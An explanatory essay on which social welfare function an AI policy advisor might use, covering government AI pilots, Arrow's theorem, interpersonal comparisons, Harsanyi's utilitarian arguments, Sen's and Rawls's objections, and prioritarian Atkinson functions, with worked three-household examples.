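# Which social welfare function should an AI policy advisor optimise?

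## What a social welfare function is and why an AI advisor needs one

A social welfare function (SWF) is a rule that ranks outcomes according to how well off each person is in them. Economists use SWFs to study taxation and climate policy and, more recently, to assess health policy. The simplest SWF ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Others give a gain more weight when it goes to someone who is badly off. Most public decisions leave some people better off and others worse off, so a government that goes ahead has judged, openly or not, that the gains were worth the losses. Expressing that judgement as an SWF lets other people inspect it.

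Governments have begun to use AI in preparing such decisions. An AI policy advisor is an AI system that compares, ranks or recommends policy options for a government, while officials make the decision. Some existing tools come close to this role, but none fills it completely yet. *Social Welfare Functions*, a page of the online textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, suggests that SWFs could help beneficial AI systems make decisions.

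### What governments already do with AI

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Gemini, Google's language model, could write federal regulations. The news organisation ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a first draft should take 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, but had not yet published it.

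Seven months later, the department issued a general policy on AI in an order dated 26 August 2026. The order's default is "Use AI when appropriate", and it requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate any AI results that go into a final action document (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). This review is a safeguard against invented citations and missing clauses. It is less help with a draft that is accurate and well written but favours airlines over passengers, because the order gives the employee no standard for judging whether the balance is right.

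British departments have started by using AI to gather evidence rather than to draft. The Department for Business and Trade's *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a prototype that takes a research question, searches databases of academic papers and recommends which ones to examine further. Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, built a more ambitious tool for civil servants, Policy Atlas, which it describes in *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*. Policy Atlas searches more than 400 million academic works and 20 million policy documents, extracts findings and scores the strength of the evidence. By September 2026, roughly 100 people in UK departments, including those for energy, health and culture, had tried it.

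That is a small pilot, and the users' comments are more informative than their number. Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, report that one research officer at the health department found the right evidence much faster, but needed as long as before to understand and weigh it. So the tool has sped up the search, but the official still makes the judgement. That may change in the next stage, when Nesta plans to add a comparison of policy options against a baseline of doing nothing, and a value-for-money analysis to help officials weigh costs against benefits. Weighing the costs to one group against the benefits to another requires some rule for doing so.

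Such choices arise even when a model only summarises. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of the University of Cambridge, tried four ways of finding the themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that they found no technical criterion for choosing among the four. Their most automated method returned 57 overlapping themes, and the researchers had to write the criteria that reduced these to nine. If even sorting themes depends on somebody's criteria, ranking policies that move money between households certainly does too.

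### Why a recommendation needs a rule

Suppose an official asks an advisor to choose between building a port, building a bus network and doing nothing. The decision affects three households that differ only in income. The yearly changes in the table are certain and already include each household's share of the cost. The projects don't affect the households in any other way.

| Household | Annual income now | Change with the port | Change with the bus network | Change with doing nothing |
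|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | £15,000 | −£500 | +£800 | £0 |
| Middle | £30,000 | £0 | +£300 | £0 |
| Richest | £90,000 | +£4,000 | −£600 | £0 |

Even the best evidence tool can only produce this table. More research on ports would make the figures more reliable, but it would not settle whether £4,000 for the richest household justifies taking £500 from the poorest. Anyone who recommends the port, or rejects it because of the poorest household's loss, has answered that question.

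An advisor that stops at the table and leaves the rest to the official needs no SWF. But people who ask for advice usually want more than a table, and calling an option "best value for money" already ranks it against the others. Adding up the pounds also applies a rule, because it treats a pound as equally important whoever receives it.

If a language model's recommendations are consistent, they imply a rate at which it trades one household's gain against another's loss, even if the model contains no explicit formula. Researchers have begun to measure such rates. The recommendations may also be inconsistent, so that no single social welfare function fits them. That would be a problem, because the advice would then depend on the wording of the request or on chance.

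SWFs belong to welfarism, the family of ethical views on which well-being alone determines how good an outcome is, and welfarism is controversial. A government may think that it must keep a promise it made to the poorest household last year, or that certain losses violate a right however much others gain. Such a government can set legal or moral limits that rule out some options, but it still has to compare the remaining ones, and it can use an SWF to do so.

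### Outcomes, well-being and Pareto improvements

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has done much to turn the theory into a working method, which he breaks into parts in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024). An outcome is a simplified description of how things could turn out. It lists the attributes of each person that affect their well-being, such as income, health and leisure. In the three-household example only income varies, so the port outcome consists of the incomes £14,500, £30,000 and £94,000.

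A well-being measure, w, turns each person's attributes into a number. Applying it to all N people in an outcome x produces a list of well-being levels, which economists call a well-being vector:

w(x) = (w₁(x), w₂(x), …, w_N(x))

The SWF ranks these lists. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y exactly when the SWF ranks w(x) at least as high as w(y). Nobody knows the results of real policies in advance, so Adler assigns a probability to each outcome and adds a rule for ranking the resulting gambles. The three-household example leaves out uncertainty.

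This scheme requires two ethical judgements. The first is the choice of w, which depends on what well-being is. Some philosophers think it consists in experiences such as pleasure and pain, others in the satisfaction of preferences, and others in goods that are valuable for a person whatever they feel or want. The framework can use any of these theories that allows comparisons of well-being between people. The second judgement is the choice of ranking rule, which Adler calls "an ethical choice". He adds that in a given legal system, particular officials or institutions have the authority to make it.

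Almost everyone in this literature accepts that an SWF should count a change as an improvement if it leaves someone better off and no one worse off (a Pareto improvement). Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, goes further and treats both this requirement and anonymity as part of what it means to rank outcomes by well-being. Anonymity requires that swapping two people's well-being levels leaves an outcome exactly as good as before, so an advisor must not favour a household because of who its members are.

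These constraints leave most policy questions open. In the example, the port and the bus network would each leave someone worse off, so neither is a Pareto improvement on doing nothing. Neither project is a Pareto improvement on the other, either.

### Why preferences alone are not enough

One way round the difficulty might be to ask the households what they want and combine the answers. The term "social welfare function" causes some confusion here, because economists have used it for two different things. Abram Bergson introduced it in 1938 for a function that ranks social states according to a stated ethical view, given how well each person fares in them. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the following decade. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a rule that turns any possible set of individual preference orderings, each only a list from best to worst, into an ordering for society.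 Arrow's version resembles a voting system. The SWFs that an AI advisor might use are of the Bergson–Samuelson kind.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can always produce a consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options solely by how people rank those two, and gives no single person the power to dictate the result. Interpersonal comparisons offer a way out because they add information that rankings lack. They are judgements that one person is better off than another, or gains more than another loses. A list of preferences shows that the poorest household wants the buses and the richest wants the port, but not how badly off the poorest household is or how much the port matters to the richest.

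The escape depends on comparing well-being between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that putting numbers on each person's well-being separately is not enough, and an example from Adler illustrates why. Suppose that well-being numbers carry information only within a single life. An analyst can learn from them that Diana prefers y to z, and that her step from x to z is larger than her step from z to y, but nothing about how Diana compares with Bob. The analyst may then multiply Diana's numbers by any positive constant, or add a constant to them, without changing the information they contain, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The table shows four people's well-being in three outcomes, before and after such a conversion.

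| Person | x | y | z | Conversion | New x | New y | New z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | 9 | 4 | 21 | none | 9 | 4 | 21 |
| Bob | 25 | 25 | 21 | × 10, − 20 | 230 | 230 | 190 |
| Chloe | 49 | 16 | 21 | × 0.1, + 3 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Diana | 1 | 36 | 21 | × 400 | 400 | 14,400 | 8,400 |
| **Sum** | **84** | **81** | **84** | | **646.9** | **14,638.6** | **8,616.1** |

With the original numbers, x and z tie for first and y comes last, but with the new ones y comes first by a wide margin and x comes last, even though nobody's life has changed. Diana's gains from x to z and from z to y were 20 and 15, and are now 8,000 and 6,000, still a ratio of four to three. Her numbers now dominate the sum only because they are measured in a much smaller unit. Adding up well-being is meaningful only if a point on Diana's scale represents as much well-being as a point on Bob's, which is an interpersonal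 comparison.

A rule that compares the worst-off people first has the same problem as a sum. It ranks x last on the original numbers, where Diana has 1, and first on the new ones, where the lowest figure in x is Chloe's 7.9. More generally, without interpersonal comparisons, every SWF that does more than follow one person's ranking will give different answers for sets of numbers that contain the same information.

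Some economists consider the whole enterprise unsound. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that no empirical test could establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, and many economists followed him. His objection has force against anyone who claims to make such comparisons by direct measurement. But Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that if no comparisons are possible, all Pareto-efficient outcomes (those where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off) are equally desirable. An advisor built on that principle could not say that feeding a starving family is worth a trivial inconvenience to a millionaire. Pivato also shows that even very weak assumptions about who is better off can narrow the acceptable outcomes to a fairly small set, so an advisor need not choose between precise comparisons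 and none.

Adler regards interpersonal comparisons as common sense, but accepts that how to make them involves contested ethical questions. He points to two methods that respect people's own preferences. One builds a common scale from the choices people would make between gambles. The other compares people by "equivalent income", the income that, combined with a standard level of health and other goods, a person would find as good as their actual situation. The two methods can disagree, and the data don't determine which one a government should adopt. Adopting either still seems better than having no way to compare the port with the buses.

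### Money and the two reasons for favouring the poor

Government economists more often use money to compare people's gains and losses. A monetary equivalent is the amount a person would pay for a change, or accept to put up with it. Unweighted cost–benefit analysis adds up the monetary equivalents and ranks policies by the total, counting each pound or dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. The method is practical because economists can estimate monetary equivalents from prices and surveys. Its weakness as a measure of well-being is that the amount people will pay depends on how rich they are.

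Adler illustrates the effect with a simulation based on US incomes and death rates. It compares the value of the same small reduction in the risk of death for 60-year-olds at the 10th and 90th percentiles of income. The reduction is worth 2.3 times as much to the richer person when measured by expected well-being, because they have a more comfortable life to lose, and 18.4 times as much when measured in money. The ratio in money is eight times larger because the richer person gives up less well-being with each dollar they pay.

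Economists describe how fast the value of extra money falls with a single number, the elasticity of marginal utility, written η (the Greek letter eta). A common formula for the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from an income c is

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1.

The value of one extra pound is the slope of this curve, which is c^(−η). If one person is on £20,000 and another is on £40,000, an extra pound is worth the same to both at η = 0. It is worth half as much to the richer person at η = 1, and a quarter as much at η = 2. The right value of η is partly an empirical question, and some official appraisal manuals specify a value.

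If η is positive, an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. This is a factual claim about utility, and it gives a reason to direct money towards the poor that someone who cares only about total well-being can accept. A second reason is the ethical view that a gain in well-being of a given size matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

The two reasons are easy to confuse because poor people usually have low well-being too. Suppose two people have the same income, but one is healthy and the other has a painful chronic illness. If a benefit would raise either person's well-being by the same amount, the falling value of money is no reason to prefer one to the other, while the ethical claim is a reason to choose the person who is ill.

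Adler's simulation gives some idea of how much each reason can add. It covers policies that reduce the risk of death by an average of 1 in 100,000, and finds the highest average cost at which each policy is still worth having. In one version everybody pays the same amount, and in the other everybody pays the same share of their income, which shifts much of the cost to the rich. Under unweighted cost–benefit analysis, the highest acceptable cost is the same in both versions. When the SWF is a plain sum of well-being, with η equal to 1, the acceptable cost is about 1.6 times as high when people pay in proportion to income as when they all pay the same amount. It is roughly twice as high if the SWF also gives moderate extra weight to the well-being of the worse off. Better evidence on how people value money could change the figure of 1.6, but the increase from 1.6 to roughly 2 depends on the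 ethical claim that the well-being of the worse off should get extra weight.

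## The utilitarian sum

A utilitarian favours the poor because extra money does them more good, and for no other reason. The utilitarian sum is the SWF that adds up everyone's well-being with equal weight, so that outcome x is at least as good as outcome y exactly when

w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + w_N(x) ≥ w₁(y) + w₂(y) + … + w_N(y).

If a policy affects two people and one gains more well-being than the other loses, utilitarians call it an improvement, whoever was better off to begin with. As Adler points out, moving a unit of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one leaves the total unchanged, so utilitarians are indifferent to it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, add that utilitarians are not indifferent to unequal incomes or special needs.

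### Why utilitarians redistribute money

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, uses the division of a cake to explain how the utilitarian sum relates to equality. Everyone gets more utility from a larger share, but each further slice adds less than the one before. If one person would gain more utility from a slice than another would lose by giving it up, transferring the slice raises the total. The total is therefore highest when everyone's marginal utility, the utility of a little more cake, is the same. If everyone gets the same utility from the same amount of cake, equal shares achieve this. If redistribution shrinks the cake, perhaps because people work less when taxes rise, a utilitarian also counts that loss and redistributes less. Edgeworth and Pigou used this reasoning to argue for progressive income tax, as *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts.

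In the three-household example with logarithmic utility (η = 1), a household's change in well-being is ln(new income) − ln(old income), which is close to the percentage change in its income. Doing nothing scores 0 because it leaves every income unchanged.

| Household | Port | Bus network |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest (£15,000) | −0.034 | +0.052 |
| Middle (£30,000) | 0 | +0.010 |
| Richest (£90,000) | +0.043 | −0.007 |
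| **Sum (before rounding the entries)** | **+0.010** | **+0.055** |

The utilitarian chooses the buses, although the port would bring the households £3,500 in total and the buses only £500. The utilitarian would still prefer the port to doing nothing, because it would cut the poorest household's income by 3.3 per cent and raise the richest household's by 4.4 per cent, which is a small net gain in utility on a logarithmic curve.

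This second conclusion is sensitive to the value of η. The next table shows the sum for other values of η, with income in units of £15,000. Each value of η has its own scale, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| η | Port | Bus network | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.233 | +0.033 | port, buses, nothing |
| 0.5 | +0.074 | +0.050 | port, buses, nothing |
| 1 | +0.010 | +0.055 | buses, port, nothing |
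| 1.3 | −0.009 | +0.056 | buses, nothing, port |

At η = 1.3 the poorest household loses 0.034 and the richest gains 0.025, so the same utilitarian now rejects the port. The buses rank above the port once η exceeds about 0.62, and doing nothing ranks above it once η exceeds about 1.14. Two advisors who agree entirely on ethics could therefore give opposite advice about the port because they used different estimates of η.

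### The impartial observer

None of this explains why anyone should add up well-being. The early utilitarians said little about this. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act but never tried to justify summing. The economist John Harsanyi offered two justifications in the 1950s. Both rely on expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. In this theory, a person gives each possible result of an option a number, multiplies it by the probability of that result, and picks the option with the highest total.

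Harsanyi published the first argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and expanded it in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). If a millionaire prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a millionaire, nobody would call his preference a moral judgement. But suppose he had to choose between the two systems with an equal chance of landing in any position in society. His own advantage could no longer sway him, and Harsanyi argues that his preference would then be a genuine moral judgement.

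The sum follows in two steps. If a society has n people with utility levels U₁ to U_n, the observer has a 1/n chance of ending up with each of them. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + U_n) / n.

This is the average utility in the society. When the number of people is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest sum. Everyone's utility has equal weight because the observer has an equal chance of being each person. In the three-household example, the observer has a one-in-three chance of being in each household. With logarithmic utility, the port therefore raises expected utility by about 0.003 and the buses raise it by about 0.018, each a third of the corresponding sum in the first table.

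The observer must also imagine being in each person's place with that person's tastes and other traits, and so ranks prospects there as that person would. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states this as a separate premise. The observer must then compare being one person with being another, which is an interpersonal comparison.

John Rawls used almost the same thought experiment and reached a very different conclusion. His choosers do not know their place in society either, but they use no probabilities and judge each arrangement by the worst position in it, a rule called maximin. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replies with the case of a New Yorker who has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight, with a tiny risk of a fatal crash.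 Maximin would require taking the dull job, however small the risk and however good the alternative. This is a strong point against maximin as a general rule for choosing under risk. It is a weaker argument for treating a choice behind a veil of ignorance, made once and for a whole society, like an everyday gamble.

Sen finds it unclear what people would choose in such a position, and he does not see why the prudent choice in an imaginary lottery should determine what is right for people who already know who they are. Ordinary people also seem to treat the two questions differently. A questionnaire experiment, *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006), found systematic differences between how people ranked risky payoffs to themselves and how they ranked distributions of income among others, and these differences held across cultural backgrounds. A survey cannot refute Harsanyi's claim, which was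 about how people should reason, but the result makes it risky to infer a public's views on inequality from its willingness to take risks.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), needs no imaginary observer. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give, which is about what is good for people rather than what they prefer, it has three premises:

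1. For each person, the ranking of risky prospects by how good they are for that person follows expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for society follows it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society.

Economists call the third premise ex ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out.

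Suppose Priya and Tom each have utility 0 in their worst outcome and 1 in their best. An outcome in between has utility p for a person if it is exactly as good for them as a gamble with probability p of their best outcome and 1 − p of their worst. Let V(a, b) be the value for society of an outcome that gives Priya utility a and Tom utility b, with V(0, 0) = 0.

Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Priya a and Tom b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Priya a and Tom 0, and tails gives Priya 0 and Tom b. Priya has a half chance of a and a half chance of 0 in both, and Tom has a half chance of b and a half chance of 0 in both. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by premise 3 they are equally good for society. Premise 2 lets us write this as

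½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b), and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

That is where the adding comes from. It remains to find the value of V(a, 0). By the definition of utility, getting a for certain is exactly as good for Priya as a chance a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Tom is at 0 either way. Society must therefore be indifferent as well, which gives V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning gives V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1). If we call the two constants α and β,

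V(a, b) = αa + βb.

The value for society is a weighted sum of the two utilities, and the proof extends to any number of people. The proof assumes that any outcome for Priya could in principle occur with any outcome for Tom, which Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. Both weights are positive because a gain to either person alone must count as an improvement. Harsanyi's original premise was weaker because it covered only cases where everyone is indifferent. From that premise, Mongin (1994) states the result as a weighted sum plus a constant, and some of the weights can then be zero or negative.

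So far, nothing makes α equal to β. A government that counted its own supporters ten times as heavily as everyone else would satisfy all three premises. Greaves accepts the criticism that the theorem on its own supports only a weighted sum. The missing assumption is anonymity, which rules out favouring people for who they are. Write f(w) for Priya's weighted utility at well-being level w, and h(w) for Tom's. Putting Priya at level w and Tom at level v must be as good as the reverse, so

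f(w) + h(v) = f(v) + h(w), and therefore f(w) − f(v) = h(w) − h(v).

Under anonymity, a move from one level of well-being to another counts for the same amount, whoever makes it. Anonymity only makes sense if we can say that two people are at the same level, so it also requires interpersonal comparisons.

### Doubts about the premises

The first premise concerns what is good for people, so it can hold even though people often break the rules of expected utility theory when they gamble. The second premise is easier to dispute. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond considered a good that can go to only one of two people with equal claims. Giving it to either person is equally good, so expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to one of them. Many people think the toss is better because it is fair. A utilitarian can answer that if being passed over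 without a chance makes someone's life worse, that harm belongs in the description of the outcome, and the sum will then favour the toss. Anyone who thinks the toss is better even when nobody's well-being depends on its fairness must reject either the second premise or welfarism.

Critics raise two objections to the third premise. The first, which Greaves reports, is that society should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs, since two people may both welcome a bet only because each is wrongly certain of winning it. Harsanyi's defenders can answer this by evaluating every prospect with a single set of probabilities, the best available, which an advisor would have to do anyway. The second is that respecting unanimous preferences before the event can conflict with equality after it, and prioritarians in particular have to decide which to give up.

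A critic who distrusts all reasoning from gambles may still end up ranking outcomes by a sum of some quantity. Harsanyi also relied on a theorem, first proved by Marcus Fleming in 1952, that does not involve risk. Its main premise is that if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, everyone else's situation does not affect which outcome is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how this premise lets us measure each person's holdings in steps of equal moral value and then count the steps, though these steps need not be equal in well-being.

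### Do the utilities measure well-being?

The other two arguments have the same gap, and Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark based the best-known objection to Harsanyi on it. Utility in the aggregation theorem is a number that economists construct from a person's rankings of gambles. It rises whenever the person is better off, but not necessarily in proportion to how much better off they are.

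Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a case where utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, the total is about 3.2. The sum of utilities favours the equal outcome, while the sum of well-being is ten in both cases. Someone who accepted all of Harsanyi's premises, and anonymity too, could therefore be a prioritarian. The premises only link the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. The utilitarian sum requires a further premise, that a gamble is as good for a person as its expected well-being. A fair bet of double or nothing on all of one's well-being would then be no worse than keeping it, which sounds too reckless to many people. The utilitarian can reply that anonymity already requires the same attitude to risk for everyone, and that neutrality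 is the least arbitrary choice. This is a respectable argument for the extra premise, but much weaker than Harsanyi's theorem.

Harsanyi never conceded that there was a gap. Greaves quotes him calling Sen's position an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", since Sen would add up the same utilities but not call them welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi failed to grasp the point but was right not to be moved by it. She argues that before decision theory, saying that one gain in well-being was twice as large as another had no precise meaning, just as calling a box "twice as big" could mean that it has twice the width or twice the volume. Harsanyi gave such comparisons a precise meaning, and under that meaning utilitarianism is true, at least in its weighted form.

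Her defence depends on there being no better way to measure well-being, but other measures have been proposed. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, draws on Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Others would ask people directly whether one improvement is larger than another. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that natural assumptions lead to a measure of welfare different from the one based on gambles, and that using this measure changes Harsanyi's theorem. Sen's question is therefore more than a verbal one for a government that already measures well-being in one of these ways.

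The dispute affects the verdict on the port, which changes between η = 1 and η = 1.3. Suppose an advisor estimates η from the risks that people accept with their income. A high estimate could mean that extra money soon stops adding to their well-being, or that they are cautious about well-being itself. On Harsanyi's definition of well-being, these are the same thing. On Sen's view, an advisor who used the whole estimate in a "utilitarian" sum could be giving extra weight to the worse off without knowing it.

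### People who gain less from the same income

Even with a perfect measure of well-being, maximising the sum can produce unwelcome results when people differ. Sen describes two people, one disabled and the other a "pleasure-wizard", where the disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income. If they have £60,000 to share and utility is otherwise logarithmic in income, the sum is highest when the disabled person gets £20,000 and the pleasure-wizard £40,000. The disabled person, who already benefits less from any given income, also receives less income. Sen concludes that the equality in the cake example was "egalitarianism by serendipity", a by-product of assuming that everyone is alike.

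Sen's objection applies only when someone is worse off and also gains less from extra money. A disabled person may be worse off than others and still gain more from an extra pound, for example by spending it on a wheelchair. A utilitarian would then give the disabled person more. When the worse-off person does gain less, Sen claims only that being worse off should count for something, not that this person must always come first.

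Harsanyi offers an opposing case. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi would treat the first patient because the drug would do that patient much more good. He expects this to match common sense, and it probably does. The case counts against giving the worse off absolute priority, but Sen did not propose that. It leaves open whether their position should have some weight of its own, and on that narrower question Sen seems to have the better argument.

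### The separateness of persons

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, objects to the reasoning behind the sum as well as its results. A person may sensibly put up with a painful operation for many healthy years, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. In Rawls's view, utilitarians extend this way of choosing from one life to a whole society, and so overlook that people are separate. When the port goes ahead, the poorest household loses £500 and the £4,000 goes to somebody else.

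Rawls linked his principle to Kant's demand that we never treat people merely as means. Harsanyi calls this a forced reading of Kant. He says that using a person as a means is using their body or abilities for others without proper concern for their interests. Someone who doesn't receive a resource because others need it more has not been used. If refusing one person's small need did count as using them, refusing another person's much greater need would be worse.

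This is a good answer for the antibiotic, which belonged to neither patient. It is less convincing for the port, where the poorest household pays out of income it already has. Harsanyi says that applying Kant's phrase even to taking someone's property would be a stretch, but whatever the phrase means, the household could fairly complain that it was made to pay for someone else's gain.

A utilitarian can also reply that the objection rules out too much. If separateness means that a gain to one household can never make up for a loss to another, it rules out the buses, which cost the richest household £600, and almost any other government decision. Rawls's point is more useful as a reason to ask who loses, and how badly off they already are, than as a ban on weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Harsanyi's observer doesn't fully answer it, though. An equal chance of being in any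 household would make the port a slightly favourable gamble at η = 1, but the poorest household has no such chance.

### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the utility monster, an extreme pleasure-wizard, in 1974. It gets so much more well-being out of resources than anyone else that the sum is highest when it receives nearly all of them. For example, a monster and three ordinary households might share a fixed total income. If utility is logarithmic and the monster gains 1,000 times as much utility as an ordinary household from the same percentage rise in income, the sum is highest when the monster has 99.7 per cent of the money and each household has about 0.1 per cent.

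Utilitarians usually reply that no such being exists. People differ in how much they enjoy things, but not by a factor of 1,000, and our intuitions may be a poor guide to a creature with a so much richer inner life. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion, since the monster's well-being is as real as anyone else's. The usual reply is sound as practical advice. As a defence of the theory, it is hard to reconcile with the standard Harsanyi applied to Rawls, because the utility monster is aimed at utilitarianism's most basic principle. Harsanyi granted that his own examples against Rawls were special situations, but insisted that counterexamples aimed at a theory's most basic principle show that it is fundamentally wrong.

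Milder versions could arise in practice if an advisor estimated a separate utility curve for each person. Under Edgeworth's measure, for example, people who notice finer differences in happiness gain more well-being from the same rise in income, so they would have a claim to more income. People would also have a reason to exaggerate how much they would gain. A government can avoid both problems by having its advisor use the same curve for everyone, as in the three-household example. The advisor would then never give a disabled person less because they gain less from money, but it would also miss cases where they gain more.

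## Prioritarian functions and other rules that favour the worse off

Sen thinks that being badly off should count for something in itself, and Harsanyi's two patients show that it should not count for everything. A prioritarian function is a rule that fits between these limits. It adds up well-being after a transformation g, so that outcome x is at least as good as outcome y exactly when

g(w₁(x)) + … + g(w_N(x)) ≥ g(w₁(y)) + … + g(w_N(y)).

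The function g always rises with well-being, so extra well-being for anyone is an improvement. It is also concave, meaning it rises less steeply at higher levels of well-being, so a one-unit gain adds more to the total when it goes to someone worse off. Economists have worked with such functions since the 1970s, but the functions have had little influence on governments so far, according to Adler and Norheim in *Prioritarianism in Practice*.

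In his applied work, Adler takes g from the Atkinson family:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or g(w) = ln w when γ = 1.

This function has the same form as the utility curve in the first section, with γ (gamma) in place of η. Evidence can partly settle the value of η, but γ expresses an ethical view about how fast gains in well-being lose importance as people become better off. A small gain to someone at well-being level w has weight w^(−γ). If one person has twice as much well-being as another, a gain to the better-off person counts half as much at γ = 1 and a quarter as much at γ = 2. At γ = 0 the function becomes the utilitarian sum.

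### Priority without equality

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known case for this view in a 1991 lecture. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) starts from an example by Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The first three columns of figures give each child's well-being in Parfit's version and the total, and the last two give the Atkinson scores.

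| Move to | Healthy child | Disabled child | Sum | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 5.30 | −0.1500 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 5.42 | −0.1511 |

A utilitarian and a prioritarian with γ = 1 both choose the suburb, while a prioritarian with γ = 2 narrowly prefers the city. Parfit doesn't say how much priority is right and thinks people must use their judgement. Surveys can show how much priority the public favours, which is a different question from how much is right.

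Nagel called the move to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit points out that two different beliefs could support it. An egalitarian, in his sense, thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. A prioritarian thinks only that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and has no objection to the gap between the children. On this view, the disabled child would have just as strong a claim with no healthy sibling. Parfit compares this to people high up a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

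These beliefs lead to different conclusions when equality results from making someone worse off. Suppose half of a population is blind, and a disease then blinds everyone else. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it in this way does some good, even though it helps nobody. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. Prioritarians avoid it because they see nothing good in a loss to one person that benefits nobody else.

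Some egalitarians accept that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect. Parfit quotes Larry Temkin, who thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is blind. Temkin still would not blind anybody, because he thinks equality is not all that matters. Moderate egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, hold that levelling down always makes an outcome worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this isn't enough, because we should also reject a theory that is wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse.

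His reply is reasonable as philosophy, but an advisor only has to get the overall ranking right, and moderate egalitarians and prioritarians would both refuse to level down. The levelling-down objection therefore gives a government a reason to avoid extreme egalitarianism, but the government needs other reasons to choose between moderate egalitarianism and prioritarianism.

### Leaky transfers

Every prioritarian function satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost and their positions aren't reversed. The utilitarian sum doesn't satisfy it, because such transfers leave the sum unchanged.

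In real transfers, the recipient usually gains less than the giver loses, and Adler uses these "leaky" transfers to compare the main rules. Suppose Ana has a well-being of 40 and Ben has 10, and a policy would lower Ana's well-being by 10. The table shows how much Ben must gain for the policy to be an improvement under each rule.

| Rule | Ben must gain more than |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 10 |
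| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 3.3 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 0.9 |
| Leximin | 0 |

Leximin, a refinement of Rawls's maximin, ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, breaking ties by comparing the second worst-off, and so on up. Under leximin, any gain to Ben, even a thousandth of a unit, justifies Ana's loss. The same gain would justify taking 10 units each from ten million people in Ana's position, since they would all still be better off than Ben. Few people would accept that. A prioritarian function gets closer to leximin as γ increases, but at any fixed γ a large enough loss to the better off outweighs a small gain to Ben.

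Adler also calculates how much leakage is acceptable when the transfer is in money. In his figures, Americans in the richest fifth have about $135,000 a year after taxes and benefits, and those in the middle fifth have about $41,000. A utilitarian who assumes logarithmic utility would take a dollar from someone in the richest fifth if at least 31 cents reached someone in the middle fifth. For a prioritarian, the minimum is 23 cents at γ = 1, 18 cents at γ = 2 and 8 cents at γ = 5. So most of the tolerance for leakage comes from an extra dollar being worth less to richer people, which utilitarians already recognise, and moderate priority adds only a little.

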